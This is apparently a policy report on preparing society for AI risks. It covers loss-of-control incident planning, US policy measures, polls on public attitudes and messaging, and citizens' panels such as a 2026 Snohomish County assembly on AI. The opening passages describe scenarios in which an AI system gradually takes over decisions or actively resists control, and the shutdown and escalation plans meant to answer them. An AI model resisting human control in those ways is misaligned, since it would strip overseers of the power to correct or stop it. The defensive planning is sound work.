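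How well a society can prepare for losing control of AI depends on how control is lost. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which institutions hand over one decision after another because AI seems cheaper or better, until nobody can oversee the results. Governments could avoid this by limiting automation in the most important roles, defend against it by requiring a person to approve certain decisions, and remedy it by removing AI systems that decide badly. This is difficult because each handover may look reasonable at the time, and the people who could take the work back gradually lose the skill to do it.

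*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers sudden and catastrophic cases. It separates events where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. The costly ones need a response plan. For accidents, it suggests automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. If a system actively resists, authorities would escalate in stages, each requiring approval at a higher level.

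No response plan can help once control is impossible to regain, so the work has to come earlier. People would need to keep physical control of essential infrastructure that no software can override. Gruetzemacher also wants countries to prepare for the harm their own response could cause. Shutting down networks or power supplies might cut off food and medicine, and leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the population could get through it. Reserves of food and medicine would also be useful in other disasters, so they are worth considering even for someone who thinks a loss of control is unlikely.

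Others think such an event would be unmanageable. Gruetzemacher attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The usual argument is that people would have no chance against a system far more capable than they are. Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outthink the system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around.

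That reply is reasonable, but the limits protect people only if the defences are already in place in every country where they matter. Somebody must also notice the problem in time, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to later work. Preparation looks worthwhile against accidents, gradual loss of control and systems of modest ability. Nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile system far more capable than people, and in that case much more depends on what developers do before they run the system.

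### What the United States has committed to

American policy in 2026 has concentrated on developers, but an executive order in June included one clear piece of preparation. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the order told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and ways to fix them. In August the government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for official reviews of frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The rules were confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish them.

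On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the president. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force that oversees AI policy (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On December 3, the task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). So the auditors will start before the companies have settled the standards. Companies that miss a deadline face no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

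Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse | Ordered in June | Prepares society, by fixing software flaws |
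| Reviews of frontier models | Voluntary | Checks developers and gives officials early information |
| White House accord | Voluntary, first deadline December 31 | Checks developers |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | Controls developers, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Controls developers, who would need approval before releasing advanced models |
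| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Controls developers, with government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on the pace of progress |

Only the clearinghouse is plainly adaptation, and it deals with a single kind of threat. The other five act mainly on the first two steps of the chain, development and diffusion, though they also contribute something to preparation. Officials can learn from reviews and audits what is coming, if the companies share the results. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, which could pay for a remedy.

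The table does not cover everything the United States is doing. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for tools to translate old and insecure code into a safer language. But a strategy that depends mostly on controlling developers does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or about models from companies outside American control. It may also be slow. Open-weight models take about six months to catch up in hacking, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

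Controls on developers also work better when the government is prepared. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, the European Union has had a similar rule since August, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that all three laws assume that whoever receives a report can trace the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. The laws do not specify how a government should develop these abilities.

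## What does the wider public know about AI risks, and what changes its mind?

Governments find it easier to fund preparation when voters ask for it. Most Americans worry about AI and want more regulation, but very few treat it as a leading issue when they vote. Concern, knowledge and willingness to act do not rise and fall together, so increasing one may not change the others.

### Many people worry, but few put AI first

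Since 2021 the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 respondents were more concerned in June 2026 and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since, although the models have improved greatly.

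The total held steady, but between 2023 and 2026 the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other questions about worry produce very different figures. The table compares Pew's result with those in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll for the magazine The Argument (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

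| Question | Who answered, in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 3,488 adults, June (McClain and Park) | 52% more concerned |
| Will AI's effect on society over 20 years be good or bad? | 5,119 adults, February (Pew Research Center) | 40% negative, 16% positive |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | Adults, September (Quinnipiac University) | 53% more harm |
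| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Adults, September (Quinnipiac University) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 registered voters, May–June (Jain) | 27% likely |
| Is AI one of your top two issues? | The same voters | 6% yes |

It is consistent for 73% of voters to be concerned when only 27% think extinction likely, because people can worry about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire. The gap between that 27% and the 6% who ranked AI among their top two issues is stranger. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Voters who thought extinction likely were only slightly more likely than voters overall to rank AI that high (about one in fourteen, compared with one in seventeen).

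Some of those voters may not have answered carefully, or may doubt that any politician could help. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

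Before the November midterm elections, voters were most concerned about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Europeans seem to have similar priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

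Public opinion can change quickly on local issues such as data centres, even when people don't become more pessimistic about AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults, most of whom took part in both. Between the first, in February and March, and the second, in June and July, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

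### Which harms people name, and what they know

In the Annenberg surveys, 69% of people expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, the highest share for any of the 13 areas covered. Children's safety online came next, at 61%, then jobs, at 58%. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected good than harm (57% against 16%). The 13 areas did not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so the ranking cannot show how those compare.

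Quinnipiac University asked about two of the larger dangers, and 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Much less is known about what the public understands. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge. When Pew tested adults in December 2022, only 30% could identify the use of AI in all six everyday examples, such as spam filters and fitness trackers. The test did not cover risk. A more useful one would measure whether people know that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, or that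 developers often cannot explain why a model gave an answer.

In March, a slight majority of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This fits the experiments in which people underestimated exponential growth, though the pace surprised some experts too.

People who use AI are less pessimistic about it. In the summer Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a good effect on the country and 29% a bad one, compared with 9% and 54% of non-users. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this does not show that using AI reassures people. Heavy users were still as pessimistic as everyone else about privacy.

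### Few messengers that people trust

Anyone who wants to inform the public starts from a low level of trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities of adults said that "AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use" for scientific and medical advances (71%), but also to replace human workers (78%) and to give the companies themselves more power (78%). People evidently see both good and bad aims in the companies.

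The public has little more confidence in the government. In February, 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Many respondents were probably judging the president more than the regulators. In September, 39% of 2,140 adults said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either party, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

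This distrust matters because companies and governments are often the first to know of a danger, as they were with the cryptography findings.

People still support AI regulation despite their distrust. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Labow reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. But respondents can agree with such proposals without giving anything up, whereas the 6% who named AI as a top issue had to choose it over something else.

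### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. If attention to one danger reduces attention to another, a public information campaign about loss of control of AI could leave people less protected from fraud or discrimination.

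In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked them to rate their concern about different risks. Headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants still worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

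This is good evidence against distraction in individuals, but weaker evidence about institutions. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every risk as serious, but a minister who spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that the experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

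But that argument needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into steps and finds weaknesses in each. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not mean anyone had stopped dealing with present harms. The paper takes more seriously a version in which technology executives resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves. Researchers would have to test that by looking at budgets and legislation, because surveys of the public could not settle it.

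The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, which people may forget within days. Campaigners would need to know whether the added concern lasts for weeks and whether anyone acts on it.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to mobilise people because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare despite open letters and international summits, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

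They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the participant chose the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message a little over three times on average. A message's score rose when people chose it as the most compelling and fell when they chose it as the least. A score of zero means the two happened about equally often.

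Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Messages about children also performed the most consistently across different wordings. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A single message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Without that message, the theme scored about zero.

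Forced choices are a good way to find out which message people prefer, because respondents cannot rate every message highly. But they yield only a ranking. The test had no control group that saw no message, so it cannot show that even the winning messages changed anyone's mind, or that the losing ones had no effect. The result also does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline about extinction can raise concern when people see it alone and still lose to a message about their jobs.

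The test also did not track whether people signed a petition or wrote to a representative. The team's focus groups give a reason to doubt that they would. Participants cared a great deal about work but seldom connected it to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People may also expect job losses to affect others rather than themselves. In June, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, but in the spring Annenberg survey only 29% of respondents, or about four in ten of those in work, feared for their own job or hours.

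Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. A larger difficulty with this strategy is that only some measures would do both. Independent testing of models and legal liability for developers would, but a retraining scheme does nothing about biological weapons, and age limits on chatbots would not stop a model that its makers had lost control of. A legislature under pressure over jobs could respond with the retraining scheme alone. The message that mobilises the most people therefore helps prevent catastrophe only if someone also links it to policies that reduce catastrophic risks.

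### The Day After

Campaigners who believe that the public can face an extreme danger often cite The Day After, a television film that follows people in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983.

ABC followed the film with a live discussion hosted by the journalist Ted Koppel. Secretary of State George Shultz spoke first, for the government. The panelists were Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state; Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary; Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser; the astronomer Carl Sagan; the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel; and the conservative commentator William F. Buckley. They disagreed sharply. Sagan warned that a real war would be even worse than the one in the film, because smoke from burning cities could cool the climate. Buckley thought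 the film was meant to weaken support for American defence policy.

Researchers had expected the film to shift public opinion and were ready to measure the change. In *Before and After The Day After* (1986), Adams and colleagues compared national survey answers from before and after the film aired and found little change in views on nuclear policy. In *Fallout from The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak found that the film did affect viewers, but mainly in how they thought and felt about nuclear war. One likely reason the effects were modest is that most Americans already dreaded nuclear war and supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, so there were few people left to persuade.

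The film may have mattered more to President Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons since long before 1983, so nobody can say how much the film contributed.

Forty years after the broadcast, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, ended their talk "The AI Dilemma" (2023) with The Day After. They admired the discussion as much as the film. In their telling, the country had faced a terrible possibility together and debated what to do about it, instead of leaving the decision to a few people. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies and their critics to hold a similar televised debate about AI.

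The before-and-after studies only partly support this idea. They show that television could make an enormous audience think about a catastrophe on the same evening, which counts against the view that people simply refuse to engage with the subject. They do not show that the broadcast changed what Americans wanted their government to do. Nearly all of the 100 million viewers could watch but not take part. The studies also reveal little about the debate itself, because researchers could not easily separate its effect from that of the film and weeks of publicity.

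Trippenbach and colleagues regard the film as a success but doubt that AI campaigners could repeat it. They point out that viewers in 1983 already knew what nuclear weapons did, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many older people remembered bombed cities. No one has seen an AI catastrophe. But as with nuclear war, much of the public is already worried. With 73% of Americans concerned about human survival, another frightening film would mostly reach people who are already frightened. An AI broadcast might achieve more by explaining the choices open to a government than by adding to the alarm.

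### Informing people or steering them

Some campaigns try to raise awareness of AI without alarming people. One is Let's Talk AI, which is led by the University of Sheffield and has its own resources for the public. In July 2026 the university presented these resources at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, along with part of Sean Lovell's documentary about the campaign. The organisers included the campaign in an exhibition of projects that involve the public in AI, according to the university's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Susan Oman, one of the researchers behind the exhibition, has argued that the evidence on public attitudes under-represents the people AI is most likely to harm.

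An exhibition and a film show that campaigners made an effort and perhaps reached people, but not that anyone learned anything. To find out whether such a campaign works, evaluators could test people's knowledge before and after it, test similar people it had not reached, and repeat the questions some months later. Without the comparison group, they could not separate the campaign's effect from that of the news, which was full of AI in 2026. They would also have to decide what counts as success, because more worry would be the wrong measure for people who already worry too much about an unlikely harm.

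Critics object that such campaigns steer opinion while claiming to inform it. Their designers choose which harms to mention, which experts to quote and how frightening to be. A campaign can also revive the deficit model if its organisers assume that anyone who knew the facts would agree with them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* shows that the worry is reasonable. It selects messages for their power to move people to act. It acknowledges that a vivid story, such as a teenager's suicide, leads people to think such cases are more common than they may be, yet it recommends stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". The harm in these stories is real, and parents have good reason to know about it. But someone who comes to overestimate the risk is less well informed than before, even if they now support a sensible law.

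Campaigners can answer that others already influence what the public thinks. AI companies advertise, and political groups in the United States are spending money to elect legislators who oppose regulation. If people who see a danger keep quiet for fear of steering anyone, these companies and groups will steer the public instead. Trippenbach and colleagues add that organised interests tend to decide issues that voters pay little attention to. This is a strong argument for speaking up, but it does not justify leaving people with a false picture, and campaigners are more honest when they advocate openly than when they present their advocacy as education.

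Some practical checks can tell the two apart. A campaign that informs people should improve their answers to factual questions, including questions whose answers are reassuring. It should cover how common a harm is as well as how bad, and where experts disagree. Its effect on opinion should also be hard to predict. The 77 people who studied GM crops for GM Nation? became both more hopeful and more worried, a result that campaigners on either side would be unlikely to seek. But they had two weeks to study the subject, far longer than the few seconds people spend on a poster or headline.

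## How does a citizens' panel work, and does it produce informed judgements?

A citizens' panel is a group of residents chosen by lottery to deliberate on a question. Organisers also call it a citizens' assembly, a civic assembly or a citizens' jury. Members spend much longer on the subject than they would reading a headline. In spring 2026, a panel met in Snohomish County, north of Seattle in Washington State, to advise the county council on how the county government should use AI.

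The council had voted 3–1 for the assembly in July 2025, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Two councilmembers from opposing parties, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, were the assembly's main supporters. Interest in the topic grew that August, when local reporters revealed through public records that city staff in the region had used ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

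### From 15,000 letters to 29 people

Panels choose their members by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Civic Genius posted about 15,000 letters to addresses from voter and tax records. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, it also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. From the people who replied, software called Panel drew 40 who together resembled the county in age, gender, race and location. Members each received $500 for about 40 hours of work, or about $12.50 an hour, which is below the state's minimum wage. The organisers also provided childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*.

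Sources disagree about how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes 40 residents starting work on the weekend of May 2, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a later discussion, also gives 40. The local reporters who covered the assembly counted 29. Barrett and Greene report that the organisers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final session, which explains most of the difference. If their figures are right, more than a quarter of those selected missed the final session.

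### What the lottery can correct

Very few people accept an invitation to join a citizens' panel, and those who do differ from the rest. Stratified selection corrects for some of these differences by setting a quota for each group. Suppose half of a county's adults are under 45, and 1% of them volunteer when invited, compared with 3% of older adults. Then 15,000 invitations produce 75 younger volunteers and 225 older ones. A simple lottery among the volunteers would give a panel of 40 only about 10 younger members. If the organisers draw 20 from each group instead, the panel matches the county on age.

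The drawback is that a younger volunteer now has a 27% chance of selection and an older one only 9%. When a panel has to meet many quotas at once, some volunteers may have almost no chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that meets the quotas while keeping everyone's chances as equal as possible.

Quotas cannot correct for something the organisers did not measure. Suppose 40% of people in every age group strongly distrust AI, and that they are twice as likely as others to volunteer. They would make up 57% of the volunteers, so a panel of 40 would have about 23 of them instead of 16, even with the right mix of ages. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking volunteers for their opinions and setting quotas for those too, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for concern about climate change. Published accounts of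 the Snohomish selection mention only demographic criteria. The panel included Jessica Rhodes, who joined because she was "very against AI", and Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, but this does not show that it reflected how common each view was in the population.

Quotas cannot correct for people's willingness to give up three weekends, since everyone who stays on a panel is willing. Small panels also vary by chance. If the population is evenly split on a question, a random group of 29 could easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction.

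### Three weekends in Everett

The members began with briefings from academics in law and technology, executives of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. The journalist who wrote the fullest report of the assembly, for KNKX, also played a small part in the event by speaking to the members about local cities' use of ChatGPT.

They then met in small groups to review a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which helps 911 call-takers decide what to ask. One member responded, "Why are we here if they're already using this". Another, Hillary Moralez, complained that the county had made many of these decisions without input from residents. Barrett and Greene present the assembly as a way to hear from the public before the county adopted AI, but some tools were already in use by the time it met.

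No county employee addressed the assembly. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members wanted to question the staff they were writing policy for. The county executive's office told KNKX that it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. This worry was reasonable, since officials might have defended tools they had chosen. But the speakers included people from technology companies, who also have an interest in the outcome, and county staff knew things about the tools that no outsider did. A session in which staff only answered questions would have done little harm to the assembly's independence.

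On the second weekend, members acted out scenarios. In one, a caller with a heart attack tried to get help from an automated 911 operator that failed to detect how serious it was. In another, a resident confronted an official over data centres. The exercise was meant to help people see other points of view, and it probably made an abstract subject easier to discuss. But the 911 scene showed members a vivid failure of a system the county did not have, since people still answer its 911 calls. Members drafted proposals partly from these scenes, so a scene in which AI helped a caller might have led to different proposals.

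Panel members put their drafts on the walls, and others attached comments. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, but some members thought 5% would be a better limit. Members also argued over whether employees should have to disclose using AI to write an email, or should not use it for emails at all.

The sharpest dispute was about scope, and *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports both sides. Rhodes wanted more time on the environmental effects of AI and thought the facilitators were "very dismissive" of the subject. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the assembly's remit was the specific question the council wanted guidance on. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the facilitators agreed to attach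 them to the final report as an appendix.

A narrow remit helped the Cambridge review board finish its work on recombinant DNA in 1976, and the panel's 29 members, with 40 hours each, could not have covered everything. But Youngblood also defended the limits as a way to focus on what the county controls directly. The county does control where companies can build data centres, and the council soon used that power.

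### What an 80% threshold does

In the last session, members voted anonymously on more than 50 proposals, and the 35 that received at least 80% support became formal recommendations. Members wanted people to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system. They also recommended regular audits, a right of appeal against harmful automated decisions, and an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

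One proposal that failed would have let the county use AI to help its employees but not to replace a whole department or type of job. KNKX reports that 79% voted for it. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing. According to Rhodes, the problem was that the county could hardly justify paying for both an AI system and all the employees whose work it did.

| Rule | Votes needed out of 29 | Members who can block | A proposal with 23 votes |
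|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 15 | 15 | Passes |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 10 | Passes |
| Three-quarters | 22 | 8 | Passes |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | Fails |
| Unanimity | 29 | 1 | Fails |

With a high threshold, a council can be confident that a recommendation has support well beyond one faction, and members have a reason to keep revising a text until sceptics can accept it. But a high threshold also lets six people out of 29 block a proposal, which favours the status quo, and it encourages wording that few people could object to. Supporters and opponents of almost any AI tool could both cite the only unanimous recommendation, which was that the county use AI only where it is the best solution, after weighing factors such as the scale of the problem and accountability.

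Chance also affects which proposals pass when support is close to the 80% threshold. If 75% of all residents would support a proposal after studying it, and members voted independently, a random group of 29 would still pass it about 23% of the time, while a proposal with 85% support would fail about 26% of the time. The proposal on replacing staff may therefore be as popular in the county as one that narrowly passed. The organisers partly allowed for this by listing proposals with between 50% and 80% support in the final report, labelled "broad support", so the council could see them.

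### What the council has done since

On June 24, just over two weeks after the assembly's last session and before receiving its report, the Snohomish County Council imposed a six-month ban on applications to build or expand data centres in unincorporated areas. Its *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* cites energy, water and noise among its reasons, along with the risk that developers would file applications while the county was still writing rules. The ordinance does not mention the assembly, so there is no good reason to credit Rhodes's appendix for the ban. The ban will expire in late December 2026 unless the council renews it.

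Members presented the report on July 8. The council then recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but this does not commit the council to anything. It is unclear whether the council has since turned any of the 35 recommendations into policy. New America's announcement of its November 2 discussion, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, describes what the assembly approved but mentions no measure that the council had adopted.

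The Herald reported in January that the council was expected to say which proposals it would and would not carry out, and why. Such a reply would let members see whether their work had mattered, even where the council rejected a proposal. Mead said in June that the council probably could not adopt everything, but he would be disappointed if it simply filed the recommendations away.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, as the outside evaluator. The evaluation should help, but FIDE was also to advise on the design, so it would be judging a process it had helped to shape.

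### Does deliberation make people better informed?

Some Snohomish members said the assembly had changed their thinking. Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI and came to see its value for translation, while Raithatha began to give more weight to fairness and other social effects. Two people's accounts cannot show how much the whole group learned. To measure that, researchers have to ask every member the same questions before and after the assembly, and ideally also ask a similar group that did not deliberate.

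The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample and invite people from it to spend a weekend or so reading balanced briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts. They then repeat the survey.

In the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people from across Britain discussed crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that the share of participants who knew that Britain imprisoned more of its population than most of Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. These are large changes for one weekend, but comparing the same people before and after cannot rule out other influences, such as the news.

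Later polls added control groups. In 2019 more than 500 American voters met in Texas for an event called America in One Room, while a separate group answered the same questions without deliberating. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that Democrats and Republicans who deliberated moved closer together than those in the control group did, and came to dislike each other less. The experiment was still imperfect, because only people willing to travel for a long weekend could take part.

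An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, dealt with that problem by randomizing the order of discussion. Everyone who came discussed both expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns, so researchers could compare people who had already discussed a topic with equally willing people who had not reached it yet. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a substantial effect on opinions about tax revenue, which few people had thought about, and only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which had been a local controversy for years.

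AI policy is probably more like the tax question for now. Youngblood told Barrett and Greene that AI policy suited an assembly because opinions about it do not follow party lines. If the parties take opposing positions on AI, later panels may change fewer minds.

There is less evidence that the effects last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up the 2019 participants and found that their voting still differed from the control group's about a year later. The paper attributes this to greater engagement with politics. A single weekend had a real effect, but someone can stay more engaged and still return to an old opinion on immigration. Persistence matters little for a panel that advises on one decision, but much more if the hope is that panels will build lasting public understanding of AI.

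### Pressure from the group and from the experts

People who deliberate might give way to the loudest member or push one another towards extremes. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, briefly discussed three political issues in groups drawn from their own city. In most groups, members' views became more extreme and more alike.

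Deliberative polls mix people with different views and give them trained moderators. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 polls. It found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become uniform, move to extremes or adopt the views of their more privileged members. Moderation may matter even when group members have similar views. In a Finnish experiment by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), like-minded groups that discussed immigration with facilitators and rules did not become more extreme.

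Much of this evidence comes from Fishkin and his collaborators, who have a stake in the method. It also transfers imperfectly to panels such as the Snohomish assembly. In a deliberative poll, people fill in a confidential questionnaire and don't have to agree, while members of a panel write joint proposals and bargain over the wording. The Snohomish members voted anonymously, which protected them from open pressure, but a large screen showed the count changing as they voted, so late voters could see which side was winning. Hiding the count until everyone had voted would have prevented this without any drawback.

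Experts may influence a panel more than its members influence one another. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on a road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. They measured the jurors' views at the start, after the information stage and after the discussions, and found that most of the change came in the information stage. This was one small jury, so the result may not be typical. If it is typical, whoever chooses the speakers has a good deal of power over the outcome.

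Youngblood was encouraged that different tables in Snohomish County arrived at similar ideas, which suggested to her that the ideas would have broad appeal. She may be right, but every table had heard the same speakers, so the agreement could also reflect the briefings.

### When the experts disagree

Researchers could test what people learned about prisons because the questions had known answers. Nobody knows how likely a loss of control over AI is, or how soon it might happen, so a survey can show that people changed their minds about it but not whether their new views are closer to the truth.

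The Snohomish assembly mostly avoided this difficulty. Al Hleileh, who runs the procurement company Civic Marketplace and spoke to the members, recalled that they asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit, and what happens to residents' data if a supplier is sold. His company sponsored Barrett and Greene's article, so his praise for the members deserves some caution, but the questions are good ones. They concern what a government owes its residents, and a computer scientist has no special authority on that. The assembly's success with them is weak evidence of how well a panel would judge a forecast of what frontier models will be able to do in three years.

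Disagreement among experts also makes it hard to brief a panel fairly. Suppose nine in ten specialists think a danger is remote. If the panel hears one speaker from each side, it may conclude that the field is evenly divided. If speakers are chosen in proportion, it may hardly hear the minority's argument, which could still be right. Organisers can invite both sides, tell members roughly how opinion divides, and ask speakers to explain what evidence would change their minds. Members could then learn where the experts disagree, even if they cannot settle the disagreement, and decide how much risk they would accept while it lasts.

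A panel's information also goes out of date quickly. The Snohomish panel ended on June 7, and its members asked for a permanent oversight board partly because they knew new issues would arise later.

Organisers could test how much a panel's conclusions depend on its experts by running two panels on the same question with different speakers. If both made similar recommendations, a council could be more confident that the choice of speakers had not determined the result. A second panel would roughly double the cost, which may be hard to justify for a county's email policy but would be a small expense for a national decision about frontier AI.

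## What have citizens' panels concluded about AI?

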